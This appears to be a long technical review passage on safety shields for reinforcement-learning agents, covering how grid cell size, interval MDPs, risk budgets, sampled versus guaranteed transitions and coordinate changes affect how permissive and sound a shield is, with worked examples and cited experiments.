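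Suppose the synthesis has deleted a cell, and take a point inside it at a distance R from the centre, where R is less than 2. The cell contains a short arc of the circle of radius R, and every state on the circle eventually enters this arc. The only action is to let the motion continue, so the synthesis deletes the cell that the state occupies one step before it enters the arc, then the cell one step before that, and so on back to the cell where the state started. It therefore deletes every cell that the circle passes through. The first deleted cell spans a range of distances from the centre, so the circles lost this way form a ring.

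The loss then spreads outwards. The cells that touch the obstacle are lost first, and together they cover a disc. A finite number of rectangles can't form an exact disc, so at least one of the lost cells extends beyond it. As the states in that cell circle the centre, they trace a ring that reaches further out. The cells that the ring crosses are lost too, and some of them extend further still. This stops only at radius 2, where the circles begin to leave the square. However fine the grid, every cell that meets the disc of radius 2 is lost, even if the obstacle is smaller than a single cell. The only other cells lie in the corners of the square. Their states leave the square as they circle, so these cells can remain safe only if the model counts leaving as safe.

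The irrational angle keeps this argument short, but almost any other angle would cause the same problem. Any border between kept and lost cells inside the disc would consist of horizontal and vertical edges, and the rotation would have to map this border onto itself. Only multiples of a quarter turn can do that. If the oscillator made a quarter turn at each step, the grid with cells of width 1 would lose only the four central cells, ignoring states exactly on cell edges.

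Li and Liu mention rotation of the plane as a case where the margin is zero and their algorithm returns an empty set. A zero margin means the oscillator is safe only if nothing ever disturbs it. If a disturbance pushed the state inwards by 0.001 units at every step, a state starting 1.5 units from the centre would reach an obstacle of radius 0.5 after 1,000 steps. A grid cannot distinguish an undisturbed oscillator from a slightly disturbed one, for which the empty shield would be correct.

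Some control over the distance from the centre can create a margin. Brorholt and colleagues also study a satellite version of the oscillator, in which the agent can increase or reduce its distance by 1% per step. A fine rectangular grid did produce a shield for this version, but it still classed a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe. The theory suggests this is because a 1% change at half a unit from the centre moves the satellite by only 0.005, which is less than the width of a grid cell. For the original oscillator, the remedy is to use cells whose edges follow the circles, such as cells defined in polar coordinates.

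### The price of smaller cells

Halving the width of the cells in d dimensions splits each cell into 2ᵈ pieces, which multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. A second halving in six dimensions brings the factor to 4,096. Bulancea and colleagues note that a linear system in n dimensions takes only n² numbers to write down, while the size of its grid model grows at least exponentially with n. In six dimensions, the equations take 36 numbers, but a grid with just ten intervals per dimension has a million cells.

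Liu's example of a steered vehicle shows how much the computation grows as cells shrink. With cells 0.2 wide, the model had 12,880 states and about 3 million transitions, and took 16 seconds to build and solve. With cells 0.05 wide, it had 782,691 states and about 1.7 billion transitions, and took 77 minutes. The number of states grew by a factor of 61, close to the 64 expected from halving the cell width twice in three dimensions. The number of transitions grew by a factor of 571, partly because the finer model also included a disturbance of 0.05, which spreads the successors of each cell over more neighbours.

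A small margin makes this worse because it requires small cells. For a linear system on a square two units wide, Li and Liu estimated a margin of 0.0031 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.196, which require cells no wider than about 0.0026. They used 0.001. At that precision, the worst case is about 4 million boxes in two dimensions, and six dimensions would need about 6 × 10¹⁹. Their algorithm often needs fewer because it splits only the boxes whose status it cannot yet decide.

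The extra cells may also bring only a modest gain. For a two-dimensional nonlinear system, Li and Liu computed an inner approximation of the largest safe set at three precisions and compared its area with that of an outer approximation, which contains the whole set. The inner approximation covered 94.9% of the outer one at a precision of 0.03, 96.9% at 0.01, and 97.9% at 0.004. A precision of 0.004 can require up to 56 times as many cells as a precision of 0.03.

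## What theory says about merged states and probability intervals

A grid merges states that lie close together. A designer can also shrink a model by dropping variables, which merges all states that differ only in those variables. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a version of the video game Pacman, where the agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost. Every coin doubles the number of states, since it may or may not have been collected. The coins don't affect how the ghost moves, so the shield doesn't need them. The model without coins still has more than 100,000 states, but it is small enough to compute a shield for.

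Dropping the coins loses nothing because the merged states have the same risk. If the dropped variable affects the risk, the model needs a range of probabilities for the merged state instead of a single one.

### Interval MDPs and the adversary

An interval MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound. For a state s and an action a, the model allows every probability distribution μ over next states in the set

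P(s, a) = { μ : lower(s, a, s′) ≤ μ(s′) ≤ upper(s, a, s′) for every s′ }

A merged state's probability interval runs from the smallest to the largest probability among the real states it contains. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to interval Markov chains in formal verification and bounded-parameter MDPs in AI. It describes such models as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary, usually called nature, picks a distribution that fits the intervals. A policy is safe if it stays within the risk limit whatever the adversary picks.

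The lowest risk of a violation that the agent can guarantee from s is β(s). It equals 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

β(s) = min over a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′)

The adversary's best choice is to give each next state its lower bound, then assign the remaining probability to the riskiest states first, up to their upper bounds.

Wider intervals help the adversary, so they make the shield stricter. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, give the example of a robot that must reach a goal with at least 65% probability. A fast action gets there in one step with 78% probability, while a more careful action has to succeed twice. If every probability may be off by 10 percentage points, only the fast action is acceptable, with a worst case of 68%. The adversary can lower the careful action's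 chances at both steps, which brings its overall probability of success below 65%. If the error is at most 5 points, the robot may use either action.

The adversary also chooses separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. This can make the modelled risk higher than the risk in any real state. Suppose a merged state contains some states where the robot's left wheel is worn and others where the right wheel is worn. Turning towards the worn wheel causes a crash 10% of the time. An agent that picks its direction by tossing a fair coin has a 5% risk in every real state. But the adversary can give both turns a 10% risk, as if both wheels were worn, so the agent's risk in the model is 10%. Designers accept this because, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes, finding the best policy without any such independence is NP-hard in general, so no known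 algorithm is fast in all cases.

### A merged state with one dangerous quarter

Suppose a warehouse robot can run or walk, and its model leaves out whether the floor is wet. In one merged state, the floor is wet in a quarter of the real states. Running on a wet floor leads to a fall 40% of the time, while running on a dry floor is harmless. The shield should block any action with a risk of falling above 15%.

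The interval for the probability of a fall runs from 0% to 40%. If a shield uses the upper bound, it blocks running in the whole merged state, including the three quarters where running is harmless. If it uses the average risk of 10% (a quarter of 40%), it allows running everywhere, including on wet floors. A shield that could observe the floor would allow running only in the 75% of states where running is harmless.

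The average is also unreliable as a measure of overall risk, because it assumes that the robot is on a wet floor a quarter of the time, and training changes which states an agent visits. If the robot learns a shorter route on which half the floor is wet, its average risk from running rises to 20%, and the shield still allows it to run.

Splitting the merged state affects the two shields differently. Suppose one half contains only dry states and the other is half wet and half dry. The upper bounds are now 0% and 40%, and the averages are 0% and 20%. Both shields allow running in the dry half and block it in the mixed one. The robot may now run in 50% of the states, up from 0% under the upper bound and down from 100% under the average. If the designer separates all wet states from all dry ones, both shields correctly allow running in 75% of the states. An averaging shield that becomes stricter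 under a finer model may therefore be blocking actions that were never safe.

### How a small spurious risk adds up

An error in the bounds matters more the longer the agent has to stay safe. Suppose every action is actually safe, but the intervals allow a 1% chance of a violation at each step, whichever action the agent takes. The worst-case risk after n steps is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With a limit of 5%, this spurious risk alone almost reaches the limit after five steps (4.9%) and exceeds it after six (5.9%).

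If the agent has to stay safe forever, no budget is large enough. When every state has the same spurious risk, the equation for β becomes

β = 0.01 + 0.99β

The only solution is β = 1. Under the model, every policy could therefore end in a violation, so no shield can guarantee safety at any limit below 100%. The result resembles the empty shield on a coarse grid, although here each error is small.

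Tighter bounds postpone the problem. A spurious risk of 0.1% per step stays within the 5% limit for 51 steps. Staying within the limit for 1,000 steps would require a spurious risk of about 0.005% per step or less.

The risk stops growing if the robot can reach a state that is permanently safe in the model, such as a charging dock. The shield can then guarantee safety over an unlimited time, but it may keep the robot near the dock. With a spurious risk of 1% per step elsewhere, the robot can spend only five steps away from the dock in total.

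### Distributions that match no real state

Even when every interval is as tight as possible, the adversary may be able to combine probabilities that never occur together. Suppose a merged state covers a whole room. When the robot leaves, it goes through a door 90% of the time and slips onto a staircase, where it always falls, 10% of the time. From the western half of the room it can reach only the west door and the west staircase, and from the eastern half only the east door and the east staircase. The risk of falling is therefore 10% everywhere in the room.

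In the interval model, each staircase has a probability between 0% and 10%, and each door between 0% and 90%. The adversary can give both staircases 10% and leave 80% for the doors. This distribution is called spurious because it satisfies every interval but no position in the room produces it. It raises the risk to 20%, so a shield with a 15% limit blocks the move.

If the model merged the two staircases into one state, the probability of reaching it would be exactly 10%, and the shield would allow the move. Splitting a state can therefore make a shield stricter in an interval model, even if all the bounds are exact. The proof that splitting cells never makes a shield stricter does not apply to interval models, because the separate bounds on the staircases no longer limit their total to 10%. Keeping the bound on the total alongside the separate bounds solves the problem in this example.

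*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) compares several ways of adding such information. It uses a system with a random disturbance divided into five equally likely parts. From one starting cell, the first part of the disturbance takes the system to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, to cell 5 or 6.

Suppose a violation is certain from cells 4, 5 and 6, and impossible from the others. The first two parts of the disturbance never lead to a dangerous cell, so the real risk is at most 60%. The models give the following worst cases:

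| Model | What it bounds | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP | each cell | 100% |
| Two-layer interval MDP | each cell, and the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 | 80% |
| Multi-interval MDP | each cell, and all five neighbouring pairs | 80% |
| Set-valued MDP | fixes 20% for each part of the disturbance | 60% |

In the plain interval MDP, cells 4 and 5 can each receive up to 40% and cell 6 up to 20%, so the adversary can put all the probability on dangerous cells. The two-layer model requires cells 1 and 2 to receive at least 20% between them, which lowers the risk to 80%. The multi-interval model adds the same requirement for cells 2 and 3, which rules out some other spurious distributions. The risk here stays at 80%, however, because the adversary can meet both requirements by putting 20% on cell 2.

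The set-valued model keeps track of where each 20% comes from. For each part of the disturbance, the adversary may choose only between the two cells that part can reach, so it can send the third part to cell 4 but has to leave the first two in safe cells.

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that a set-valued model is at least as tight as a multi-interval model with the same cells and the same division of the disturbance, however the designer groups the cells. In the set-valued model, any group of cells receives all the probability of the disturbance parts that always land inside it, and none from the parts that cannot reach it. The group's total probability therefore satisfies any bounds the multi-interval model could impose on it.

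The difference can be large in practice. Gracia and Lahijanian tested the models on a simple wheeled vehicle that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, using 27,001 cells and 37 parts of the disturbance. The interval MDP guaranteed an average success probability of 0.048, while the set-valued model guaranteed 0.411. In simulation, the interval MDP's controller succeeded with probability 0.866 and the set-valued model's with probability 0.913. Both models used the same cells, so the higher guarantee came from removing spurious distributions. Finding the controller took 10.6 minutes with the set-valued model and 4.7 minutes with the interval MDP. The multi-interval model took almost six hours and guaranteed 0.218.

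Dividing the disturbance into 101 parts raised the guarantees to 0.479 for the interval MDP and 0.707 for the set-valued model, again with the same cells. A low guarantee therefore does not always mean that the cells are too large. These figures also include the probability of reaching the target, so they do not directly measure how permissive a safety shield would be.

### When a merged model costs almost nothing

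Under some conditions, an agent shielded on a merged model can earn almost as much as the best safe agent. The proof relies on a risk budget that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add to each state, which is the probability of a violation the agent is still allowed. When the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. No state may receive less than β, the lowest risk achievable from that state.

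For example, an agent with a budget of 5% and two equally likely next states may assign 10% to one and 0% to the other, as long as it can stay safe after reaching the other. If the probabilities and β are exact, every policy that follows these rules is safe, and the best of them earns as much as the best safe policy.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to merged states and uncertain probabilities by requiring the budgets to balance even under the adversary's worst choice. Its safety proof requires merged states to have the same safety labels, the same actions and the same set of possible distributions over merged next states. The computed risk at the start must also be within the limit. The proof of near-optimality adds two conditions:

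- The computed risk at the start must be strictly below the limit, which leaves some slack.
- The model must be conditionally deterministic, meaning that the sequence of merged states and actions determines which real states the system passed through.

Pacman without coins seems to meet the condition on histories. If every game starts with the same coins, the agent's path shows which ones it has collected.

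Let e be the largest error in the computed values of β, p the risk limit, and β₀ the computed risk at the start. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, then for every safe policy there is a shielded one that earns at most 2Bε less, where

ε = e / (e + p − β₀)

With an error of 0.001, a limit of 5% and a starting risk of 1%, ε is about 0.024. If B is 100, the loss is at most 4.9. If the slack p − β₀ is only 0.001, ε rises to 0.5 and the bound on the loss rises to 100. If β is exact, the shield causes no loss.

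The warehouse robot shows how merging can violate these conditions. Wet and dry floors have different probabilities of a fall, so their states do not share a set of distributions. The designer could fix this by giving both the full interval from 0% to 40%. The theorem would then apply, but the shielded agent would be compared only with policies that are safe even if dry floors are as dangerous as wet ones. Running only on dry floors is not one of those policies, so the theorem would hold even if the shield blocked it.

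Merging states can make an agent perform worse even if the merged states are equally dangerous. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a prize lies behind a door. Opening the door carries a 10% risk whether or not the prize is there, and the agent's overall risk must not exceed 5%. An agent that sees the coin can choose to open the door only when the prize is there. It then opens the door in half of all runs, so its overall risk is exactly 5%.

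The risk is the same whichever way the coin lands, so there is no obvious reason to include the coin in a safety model. But if the model included it, the agent could assign a budget of 10% to one outcome and 0% to the other. Without the coin, the agent has to assign the same budget to both outcomes, so it can open the door at most half the time when the prize is there, and it wins half as often. The condition on histories excludes this case, because the merged states do not show how the coin landed.

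For intervals that a program has estimated from data, the 2026 paper proves a similar bound in which ε has an additional term:

ηH / (κ + ηH)

Here η is the largest error in the transition probabilities, κ is the slack in the estimated model, and H bounds the expected number of steps until the run ends in a violation or becomes permanently safe. With η = 1%, H = 5 and κ = 5%, this term alone is 0.5. As with the spurious risk, a small error per step grows with the length of the task.

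### Blocking that no finer model removes

Some blocking is not caused by merged states. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can in general be both safe and maximally permissive. Their proof uses an exact model with five states, in which a random fork has a risky action on each side.

If a policy takes both risky actions, a safe shield must overrule it on at least one side, say the left. The shield must then also overrule a policy that takes the risk only on the left, because the two policies behave identically up to that point. But the agent goes left only half the time, so this second policy stays within the limit of one half. Heck and colleagues extend the result to every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

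A shield that allows some risk therefore has to assume what the agent would have done elsewhere. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every branch it has not observed, so it is always safe but blocks both risky actions at the fork. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on those branches, so it never overrules a safe policy. However, it allows both risky actions at the fork, and an agent that takes both is certain to end in a violation.

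A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. At the fork, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left, and another only on the right. Others divide the risk, for instance by allowing each risky action with probability up to one half. None is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others forbid, so the designer has to decide which safe behaviour to give up.

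Heck and colleagues approximate saturated shields by going through a log of an agent's choices and allowing each one if the shield remains safe. The order matters because early choices can use up the risk available for later ones. Huynh and colleagues instead search for the controller that permits the most state-action pairs. This target is clear, but several controllers can tie for the highest count.

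The choice of shield can greatly affect how much freedom an agent has, even when the model is exact. In one experiment, Heck and colleagues used a 15-state model of a slippery corridor with a pit. An agent that ignored safety had a 12.5% risk of falling in, below the limit of 20%. A classical shield, which tolerates no avoidable risk, still allowed only 2% of the agent's choices, while a shield built from logged choices allowed 96.8%. The pessimistic shields in their experiments allowed the same actions as the classical ones, so the pessimistic shields' guarantee gave the agent no more freedom in practice.

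To find out how much blocking comes from merging, a designer therefore has to compare shields of the same type on the coarse model and on a finer or exact one. Comparing a pessimistic shield on a coarse model with a saturated one on a fine model would mix the effect of merging with the effect of shield type.

Risk budgets avoid the impossibility result by giving the shield more information. Before the fork, the agent can assign a budget of 100% to the left and 0% to the right, which averages to the permitted 50%. The shield then allows the risky action on the left and blocks it on the right. Another agent can choose the opposite split, so both can keep their preferred policies. But if the model merges the two sides, the agent has to assign 50% to both, and it can take the risky action on its preferred side at most half the time.

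## Synthesis experiments that vary the cell size

A nested refinement provably never makes a shield stricter, but the theory doesn't establish how small the cells must be for a shield to be usable. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues looked for that size by computing shields for several models, at two or three cell widths each, and checking whether the start state was controllable.

Two of the models are the cruise-control task and the bouncing ball. The third is an oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank between two limits while consumption follows a 20-second cycle with random deviations. Once switched off, the pump has to stay off for two seconds. The fourth is a DC-DC converter, a circuit that turns 10 volts into 15 by alternately storing energy in an inductor and releasing it. Its output must stay within half a volt of the target.

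| Model | Cell width | Cells | Successors from | Time | Start state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 2 points per dimension | 2 min | rejected |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 2 to 4 points | 13 to 36 min | accepted |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 points | 3 min | rejected |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2 to 4 points | 32 min to 5 h 23 min | accepted |
| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 points | 41 s | accepted |
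| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3 or 4 points | 2 to 4 min | rejected |
| DC-DC converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 2 to 4 points | 4 to 18 min | accepted |
| DC-DC converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 2 to 4 points | 16 to 79 min | accepted |
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | 2 points | 2 min | accepted, but a test run was unsafe |
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | 4 to 16 points | 2 to 11 min | accepted |
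| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | 2 to 16 points | 17 to 57 min | accepted |
| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | rejected |
| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | accepted |

The threshold therefore lies between widths 1 and 0.5 for cruise control and between 0.2 and 0.1 for the oil pump. In both cases, the finer grid halves the cell width of the coarser one, so the monotonicity theorem applies.

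If the simulator is accurate, a rejection based on sampled points is conclusive for its grid. Some real state makes each sampled transition, so the exact cell model contains all of them and perhaps others. Extra transitions can only delete more cells, so a start state that fails in the sampled model also fails in the exact one. Brorholt and colleagues tried the coarse cruise-control and pump grids with only two points per dimension, but more points could not have produced a sound shield on those grids.

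JuliaReach over-approximates the transitions, so any shield it yields is safe, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists at that cell size. For the ball at width 0.02, only sampling produced a shield, so it remains unknown whether the exact transitions would allow one.

### Why a safe start state fails

*Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) computes shields for a random walk that is simple enough to show where the threshold comes from. The agent must cover a distance of 1 before the time reaches 1. A fast move covers 0.17 and takes 0.05, while a slow move covers 0.10 and takes 0.12. The actual distance and time can each differ from these figures by up to 0.04. A cell's successors can be computed by addition, so neither sampling nor loose bounds affect the result.

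In the worst case, a fast move covers 0.13 and takes 0.09. Eight fast moves are therefore always enough, and they take at most 0.72, so the start state is safe with 0.28 to spare. But the shields at cell widths 0.1 and 0.05 permit no action from that state. Of the four widths Brorholt compared, 0.02 is the largest at which the agent may move from it.

Rounding causes this. At width 0.1, a fast move may advance the agent by only one cell of distance while using one cell of time. Distance and time can therefore both reach 1 on the tenth move in the model, which is too late. The last three columns below follow from the rules of the walk.

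| Cell width | Cells | Worst fast move in the model | Fast moves needed | Latest safe departure from distance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 144 | covers 0.10, takes 0.10 | 10 | none |
| 0.05 | 576 | covers 0.10, takes 0.10 | 10 | none |
| 0.02 | 3,600 | covers 0.12, takes 0.10 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 57,600 | covers 0.13, takes 0.09 | 8 | 0.28 |

Reducing the cell size from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of cells but does not improve the result for the start state. At 0.005, a worst-case fast move spans exactly 26 cells of distance and 18 of time, so the rounding loss disappears and the latest departure matches the true one.

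The shields built with cell widths 0.02 and 0.005 both accept the start state, but they differ in how much freedom they leave the agent. At width 0.02, an agent that has not moved by time 0.10 has no permitted action, although it could in fact wait until 0.28.

### Guaranteed and sampled successors

For the ball, Brorholt first tried to derive the successors of a cell symbolically. This worked while the ball was in free flight but failed when it might hit the ground. The algebra program Maple returned intermediate equations hundreds of lines long.

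JuliaReach avoids the algebra, but it has to bound the motion separately for every cell and action. With 3.6 million cells and two actions, that is 7.2 million calculations of 100 time steps each. JuliaReach took 41 hours, while sampling four points per dimension on the same grid took 19 minutes, about 130 times faster. The two shields largely agree, though JuliaReach's is slightly stricter. The ball is a favourable case for JuliaReach because its motion between bounces is linear, so the gap would probably be wider for a nonlinear system.

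Extra samples add much less computation time than extra cells, so a designer who has settled on a grid has little reason to limit the number of samples. Going from 2 to 16 points per dimension at width 0.01 multiplied the number of simulations by 64 but the total time by only 3.4. Two points per dimension at width 0.01 and four at width 0.02 required the same number of simulations, about 14 million for each action, yet the finer grid took more than seven times as long.

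To measure how many transitions sampling misses, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball, simulated one random action from each, and checked whether the sampled model contained the resulting transition. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, it contained more than 99% of the transitions. Adding points raised this percentage more than shrinking the cells did. In the earlier thesis, Brorholt compared shields built from 16 and 256 points per cell. They differed in 88 of 520,000 cells, and the one built from 256 points was stricter.

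Both figures are reassuring, but they are averages over the state space. Most missed transitions are harmless because they lead to controllable cells. The dangerous ones lead to cells the shield should have avoided, and one of those can matter more than thousands of harmless omissions.

### The converter at width 0.05

Shields computed with three or four points per dimension reject the converter's start state at this width, so the exact cell model must reject it too. The two-point shield accepts this state, so it was computed without some of the true transitions, and the soundness proof does not cover it. Even so, a random agent had no unsafe runs in a million episodes under this shield.

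The omission may be harmless. Each missing transition is possible from some state, but the chain of transitions that rules out the start state may combine steps that no single run can make in succession. If so, the two-point model happened to give a more accurate result because it left out part of a spurious sequence. The finer grids fit this explanation, since they accept the start state with two, three and four points. The converter can probably stay safe from its start state, and the coarse grid was too strict.

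But a shield must allow only safe actions, because the agent may choose any action the shield allows. It is not enough that one safe strategy exists. The two-point shield could accept a start state that is truly safe and still allow a fatal action later, as the ball's two-point shield did at width 0.02.

The test limits the risk only for a random agent. A million episodes without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that such an agent's chance of a violation is below about five in a million per episode. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may behave safely on its own and never test the shield. However, a random agent is unlikely to complete a long, specific sequence of actions. If a violation requires 40 particular choices in a row between two actions, the chance of making them all is about one in a trillion. A trained agent could make them in every episode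 if the states along the way give high rewards.

A direct check would compare the coarse two-point shield with the four-point shield at width 0.01, whose cells nest inside the coarse ones. If both shields were exact, refining the grid could add allowed actions but not remove any. Any action that the coarse shield allows and the fine one forbids would therefore be a good place to search for a violation.

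Another argument for sampling is that coarse cells leave some slack. A cell model allows for many outcomes that cannot happen, which may make up for a few real ones that are missing. Brorholt and colleagues offer this as one reason why their shields held up in tests. But the slack varies. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) computes how large a disturbance a controller built on cells can tolerate. For a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration the controller sets, refining the grid reduced the margin that the controller had without being designed for it. The tolerated disturbance also shrank towards the border of the safe region, where it matters most for a shield. With a fixed number of points per cell, finer cells also bring the samples closer together, so it isn't clear whether refinement makes missing outcomes more or less dangerous.

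Peper and colleagues offer a statistical certificate for missed transitions. They draw N states at random from the whole state space and record the transition that each one makes. Let c₁ be the number of different transitions that appear exactly once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that a further draw reveals an unrecorded transition is at most

c₁/N + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/N)

For the car that must rock its way out of a valley, about 1.4 million draws brought this bound below 1% at 99% confidence. Peper and colleagues conclude that the model then contains every transition that makes up at least 1% of draws. This is true but uninformative, because no transition between two cells can reach 1% when each of the grid's 10,000 equal cells receives only 0.01% of draws. To catch every transition that a tenth of a cell's states make, the bound would have to fall to 0.001%, which would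 take more than a trillion draws.

The case for guaranteed bounds is strongest when a trained agent will spend a long time near the edge of the safe region. The guarantee holds for every agent, including one whose rewards would lead it to a hole in a sampled shield. But guaranteed bounds make the shield less permissive and take longer to compute, as the ball at width 0.02 shows. Sampling works with any simulator and can produce a usable shield where the guaranteed method finds none. A real converter differs somewhat from its model, so even a shield proved safe for the model needs testing.

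The two methods work well in sequence. Sampling's rejections are conclusive, so a designer can use it to rule out an unworkable cell width in minutes and run the 41-hour calculation only on a grid that passes.

### UPPAAL COSHY and the edge of the grid

*UPPAAL COSHY* presents a tool that automates the sampled method. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues divide velocities from −13 to 13 into 1,300 intervals and heights from 0 to 11 into 550. They use one copy of this grid for the ball in motion and another for the ball at rest, for a total of 1.43 million cells. Synthesis took 218 seconds with three points per dimension. They note that a coarser grid gives a less permissive shield or one in which no action is safe, but report no cell widths or permitted shares for those grids.

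Merging neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions reduced the finished shield from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 rectangles without changing any permission. For the converter, 136,800 cells became 571 rectangles. Most of the small cells therefore allow the same actions as their neighbours, and the resolution matters mainly along the borders between different sets of allowed actions. Describing the ball by its energy instead of its height gave a shield with only 1,300 cells, though this also changes the shape of the cells.

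The tool handles chance less thoroughly than the 2023 experiments did. It draws random outcomes at random, whereas those experiments sampled them systematically or used the worst case, so it can miss an unlikely but dangerous bounce. The user can request several draws per point, and Brorholt and colleagues used 20 for the converter but only one for the ball. An agent trained under the ball's shield never failed in 10,000 test runs of 120 seconds, which puts the risk per run below 0.053% with 99% confidence. A million episodes without a failure would give a bound about a hundred times lower.

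A ball can also move too fast or too high for the grid. The tool sends every such run to a dummy cell, which the run can never leave, and reports an error by default. The user can instead declare the dummy cell safe or unsafe, or have the tool label it by sampling states outside the grid. For the ball, the tool chose "unsafe" because the samples included states that may never occur, such as a height of 22 with a velocity of 26.

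Declaring it either safe or unsafe for the ball to leave the grid can distort a comparison of cell widths. If leaving is unsafe, the edge of the grid acts as an extra obstacle. Larger cells lose more safe actions along it, as they do along a real obstacle, so the comparison includes losses at an artificial boundary. If leaving is safe, the model leaves out the ball's return, and the soundness proof does not cover what happens when a real ball comes back.

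In the thesis, Brorholt allowed every action outside the grid and chose bounds wide enough that every action was also allowed in all cells near the sides and top. Checking these cells is sensible in any experiment on granularity, because it can show that the bounds are not causing the restrictions. The version of the tool's shield that counts leaving the grid as unsafe would fail this check, since it forbids hitting a fast ball near the edge.

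### From a threshold to a curve

Testing two or three cell widths per model is enough to bracket a threshold, which may be all an engineer needs to build a working shield. It doesn't show how permissiveness changes with cell size, or even whether the shield was empty on the grids where the start state was rejected.

Computing time does not explain the missing curve of permitted share against cell width. Cruise control has eight times as many cells at width 0.5 as at width 1. If each doubling of the width cut the computing time by a factor of eight, all the coarser grids together would add only about a seventh to the time for the finest. A useful sweep would compute successors in the same way at several nested widths and report the permitted share at each. Heck and colleagues plot the ratio of allowed choices, but against the number of steps spent building the shield. In most cases the ratio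 came close to its maximum after 40,000 steps.

In the nearest equivalent from 2026, Peper and colleagues varied the number of cells per dimension in three models and measured the share of truly safe states they could verify. That share rose as the grids became finer. Using boxes, they verified 8.1% of these states for the car in the valley with 20 cells per dimension and 83.6% with 100. For the steered vehicle, also using boxes, they verified 9.4% with 20 cells per dimension and only about 20% with 60, although the finer grid had 27 times as many cells.

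These numbers do not directly measure a shield's permissiveness. Peper and colleagues verified a fixed controller that had to reach a goal, so loops from a cell to itself, which are harmless for a shield, could make verification fail. In the car's model, the share of cells with such loops fell from 66% to 4% between the two grids, which probably accounts for part of the steep rise. Their measure also omits the loss of safe area in cells that straddle the border of the safe region, because it counts only cells that lie wholly inside. Coarse grids have more of their area in these border cells.

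Another approach calculates how much a given grid could be missing. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) builds a pessimistic model and an optimistic model on the same cells. It applies to monotone systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. The water tank's level is monotone because a fuller tank now means a fuller tank later under the same inflow and demand. To prevent an overflow, the pessimistic model follows only the highest level in each cell, and the optimistic model follows only the lowest.

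If the pessimistic model has a controller, the real system has one too. If even the optimistic model has none, the real system has none, and smaller cells will not help. When only the optimistic model has a controller, the question stays open, but the cell widths limit the uncertainty. Let ηⱼ be the largest cell width in dimension j, and let αᵢⱼ bound how fast the next value of variable i grows with variable j. If the pessimistic model has no controller, then none can meet a slightly stricter requirement, tightened by the cell widths, when disturbances of size

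εᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ηⱼ

can affect each variable i. Halving every cell width halves these disturbances.

The method needs only one successor calculation per cell, action and range of disturbances, and unlike ordinary sampling, it preserves the safety guarantee. But it only works for safety properties under which lowering a safe state always leaves it safe, such as "never overflow" but not "never overflow and never run dry".

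## Experiments that change the shape or placement of the cells

Two grids with the same number of cells can produce very different shields. In the cart-pole task, a 20 by 20 grid (400 cells) over angle and angular velocity gives an empty shield. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced the angular velocity with a shifted version of it, 400 cells gave a shield that looks much like the one from a 30 by 30 grid in the original coordinates.

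### Computing a shield in other coordinates

A transformation f gives each real state s a position f(s) in new coordinates. The designer divides the new coordinates into cells, but usually knows the dynamics only in the old ones. To find where an action a can lead from a cell C, the synthesis therefore goes back and forth:

1. Map C back to the set of all real states whose new coordinates lie in it.
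2. Apply the original dynamics to those states.
3. Map the results forward and record every cell they touch.

The successors of C are f(δ(f⁻¹(C), a)), where δ is the original dynamics. The rest of the synthesis stays the same. In state s, the agent may take any action that the shield allows in the cell containing f(s).

The shield is sound for any f. The real state is always among the states step 1 collects, so step 3 records the cell the system enters.

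If f maps several real states to the same point, step 1 returns all of them, so the shield also has to guard against the successors of states the system is not in. An invertible f maps no two states to the same point, so it adds no loss beyond what the cells already cause.

### Energy for the ball, polar coordinates for the satellite

The bouncing ball's mechanical energy stays constant in free flight. For a ball of mass 1 at height p with velocity v, it is

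E = 9.81p + v²/2

If the agent doesn't hit the ball, gravity reduces its upward velocity by 0.98 metres per second in one control period of 0.1 seconds, and its energy does not change. The cell with energies from 60 to 64 and upward velocities from 2 to 3 metres per second therefore has only two successors, which cover the same energies and have velocities from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. A rectangle of almost the same area in height and velocity, from 5.6 to 6 metres and from 2 to 3 metres per second, has four successors on a grid of such rectangles, because the ball's height also changes.

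Energy also suits the safety property. The agent can hit the ball only at a height of 4 metres or more, and the ball needs an energy of at least 39.24 to reach that height. This limit is a straight line in energy and velocity, whereas in height and velocity it is a curve that a rectangular grid has to approximate in small steps.

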